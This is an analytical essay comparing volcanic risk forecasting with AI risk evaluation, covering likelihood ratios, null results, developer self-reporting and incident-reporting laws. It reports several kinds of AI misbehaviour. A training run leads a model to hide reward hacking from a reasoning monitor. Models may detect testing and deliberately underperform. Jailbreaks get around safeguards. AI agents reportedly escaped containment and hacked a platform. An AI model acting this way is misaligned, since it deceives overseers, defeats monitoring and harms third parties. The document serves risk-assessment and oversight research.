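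Panels also need a rule for lowering an estimate. According to Sheldrake and colleagues, the Montserrat committee would consider the eruption over only after at least a year with no low-frequency earthquakes linked to active magma, average sulphur dioxide emissions below 50 tonnes a day, and no measurable deformation of the volcano. Because the committee set these conditions in advance, growing demands for economic development could not easily shorten the wait. An AI panel could likewise specify how many unsuccessful trials, over how many generations of models, would justify a lower estimate.

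### Describing the capability separately

GeoNet's alert levels describe what a volcano is doing, and its scientists estimated the probability of an eruption separately. Separating the two works only if someone actually makes the estimate. AI developers usually don't, and set thresholds for capability but not for risk. By contrast, US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

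Separate statements also let each specialist answer only what they know about. In SaferAI's pilot exercise, Murray and colleagues divided the malware step into the probability that criminals could access a model's capabilities and the probability that they would succeed if they had access. They asked the cybersecurity experts only about the second. Access depends on safeguards, theft and freely downloadable models, so the developer or a police analyst may be better able to judge it. Whoever does so should not assume that safeguards work well, because in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to biological misuse.

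A description of capability should also include the severity of the possible harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 safety benchmarks and finds that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, of which 14 give reasons for their levels. It recommends combining test results with estimates of how often the tested situation arises in real use. In one example, the model Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.978 on self-harm, a failure rate of 2.2%. Multiplying that rate by an exposure of 5 in 10,000 gives a risk of about 1 in 100,000. Two models with the same failure rate can therefore carry very different risks if people use them for different things.

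### What a pass can distinguish

Biggs and colleagues could measure the diagnostic value of ground deformation because they had records from 198 volcanoes, only some of which erupted. An equivalent count for AI would need models known to have a practical capability and models known to lack it. Two trials with models from mid-2025 provide part of that count.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, with and without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. But in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices gained no clear advantage from AI (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

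Models of that generation would therefore have passed a written test of how much they help novices, but not a practical one. This is a real example of a pass without the capability that matters, so the probability of such a pass is clearly not close to zero. It will probably grow as written tests become easy for every new model. If the share of incapable models that pass in the invented example rises from 30% to 80%, the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 3 to about 1.1. A pass then raises the harm probability only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

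Evaluators therefore have to estimate the ratio again for each generation of models. They can prepare by asking how a model might pass a test without having the capability. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) offers a starting point in BenchRisk, which lists ways users might misinterpret benchmark results and rates benchmarks by how well their designers guard against each. Its likelihoods are assessors' ratings, so an analyst can't put them directly into Bayes' rule.

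A developer can keep an old AI model and test it again years later with better methods, whereas volcanologists cannot go back and examine the inside of a volcano during past unrest. AI researchers could therefore gradually build a record of which early evaluation scores had been good evidence of what those models could do.

### Null results

A negative result is useful only to people who know about it and know how likely the test was to detect the capability. Hong and colleagues registered their trial and its main measure in advance, so other researchers would have noticed if the results had never appeared. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the three interesting ones, outsiders get a distorted record.

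How researchers record a null result matters too. In this trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with AI to without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. More detailed data slightly favoured AI, with a larger share of the AI group getting through at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

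An entry that said only "no significant difference" would leave out all this information. If the entry gives the number of successes in each group, a later analyst can calculate how probable the result was under any hypothesis, including ones nobody had thought of in 2025.

A failed test is also weaker evidence if the evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do. In the invented example, a fail lowers the probability of the capability to 6% and the harm probability to 1.2%. If there is a 20% chance that poor instructions or missing tools would have made any model fail, the probability of the capability falls only to 14%, and the harm probability to 1.4%. Intelligence analysts who see no troop movements similarly have to ask whether collection has failed. A record of a null result should therefore include how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the capability.

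### Developers who report their own results

Montserrat's advisory committee was separate from the observatory and had no commercial interest in its findings. AI developers run many of the important tests on their own models, decide what to publish, and profit if the model goes on sale. An analyst should therefore estimate how likely the developer would be to publish the same report under each hypothesis, as Zlotnick recommended for refugees' stories about missiles in Cuba.

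The difference can be large. Suppose a developer runs three independent versions of the test in the invented example and publishes a fail if there is one. A model with the capability fails at least one version 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and a model without it does so 97% of the time. The reported fail, though true, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.28 instead of 0.14, and leaves the probability of the capability at 11% instead of 6%.

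Outside testing is the best response to this problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for biological and chemical weapons, computer security and manipulation. It also covers whether the model can tell that it is being tested and whether it deliberately underperforms, which could make even an honest developer's results misleading.

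California's SB 53 takes the approach named in the title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. These checks depend on people being free to report what they know, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they make a report or take part in a government investigation. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who can see every test a developer ran, including the unpublished ones, could remove most of the distortion in the example above.

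### Safeguards and attackers that adapt

A developer may respond to a test result by adding safeguards, whereas a volcano does not respond to a forecast. Suppose that in the invented example a pass leads to safeguards that cut the probability of harm from a model with the capability from 4% to 2%. The probability of harm after a pass is then 1.6%, which is lower than the 1.9% before the test. The greatest danger comes from a model that has the capability but fails the test, because it gets no extra safeguards. In the example, the chance of such a model is 3%.

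Intelligence analysts face the same difficulty when a warning of war leads a government to mobilise. They too can give one forecast with the response and one without it, here 1.6% and 2.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for biological risk. Its experts' median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

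Those two figures are more useful to an official than a single forecast that mixes both cases, because the official can influence which case applies. But the lower figure assumes that the safeguards work. Attackers look for ways around safeguards, so an estimate of how well the safeguards work should expire sooner than the estimate of what the model can do. Renewing it requires someone to keep attacking the safeguards.

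### Indicators that change under pressure

Measuring a volcano's gas does not change how much gas the magma gives off, but training an AI model can change an indicator while the behaviour it was meant to reveal continues. Google's report gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of a shortcut.

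Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on this written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

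If we assume that the reasoning mentions hacking only when hacking occurs, the absence of any mention lowered the odds of a hack by a factor of about nine (1 / 0.112) at the start, but by a factor of less than three by the end. Anyone still using the old ratio would have been reassured as mentions of hacking became rarer, even though hidden hacks were becoming more common.

Governments weaken indicators on purpose when they hide their preparations for war, but AI training can weaken them without anyone intending it. The best defence is to keep some indicators out of training and to re-estimate their likelihood ratios whenever the training method changes. Google's comparison of two runs is a good model for this check, but it requires access to the training process, which outside evaluators rarely have.

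### Scoring forecasts without catastrophes

Aspinall and Wadge had 110 forecasts to compare with events on Montserrat. For AI, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harms that can be directly linked to AI systems, which makes risk models hard to validate. They mention biological weapons as a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can be.

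That limit will not settle current disagreements. Even ten years without a catastrophic epidemic would be only about 1.13 times as likely under a forecast of 0.3% a year as under one of 1.5%. By then the models the forecasters had in mind would be long out of use.

Forecasts about the measurement link can be scored much sooner. Forecasters can give probabilities for test scores and trial results, and a year of new models would supply dozens of outcomes to check them against. A good record would be valuable evidence that a forecaster understands what the models can do, but it should not be presented as a record of forecasting harm.

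Computer crime is the most promising area for scoring the harm link, because attacks are frequent and some losses are counted. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly estimates of real damage show no effect, its makers should review it. The review would have to determine whether the forecast was wrong or defences had improved, so the forecast should include an estimate of what defenders will do.

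### Incident reports as outcomes

Laws that require developers to report incidents could supply some of the missing outcomes. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

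The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals once a year. These totals will not identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025), so nobody outside the government will be able to test the harm link by checking whether the models with the highest test scores caused the most incidents. Forecasters can still predict the yearly total, which would make a useful seed question.

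The threshold for reporting is another obstacle. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. Volcanologists learn a great deal from unrest that ends without an eruption, but a register that leaves out incidents like this one lacks the equivalent evidence. It will also contain very few cases. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of a reportable incident in a year, the office would expect one report a decade.

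The office is better placed than the public to score forecasts. Large developers also have to send it confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so it will have some of the forecasts as well as the outcomes. If it asked developers to include a probability and a time window, it could score the forecasts privately and publish only the average score, which would reveal no trade secrets. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Including near misses in that information would do the most to make scoring possible.

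Even a fuller register would include only the incidents that developers notice. The 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than a careless one with the same models. A rise in reports could mean more danger, more users or better monitoring. To tell which, analysts would need to know how many people used each model and how closely the developer monitored it, just as volcanologists need to know which instruments were working.

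New York's RAISE Act will provide a second set of incident reports from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline, according to the news site The Paypers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and Illinois laws, which also cover incident reporting. Where a developer must report the same kind of incident to two states, officials could compare the reports to find incidents that the developer reported to only one. They would have to remove duplicates before adding up the reports. They would still miss incidents that a developer hid from both states, unless members of the public reported them to California, which also accepts public reports.
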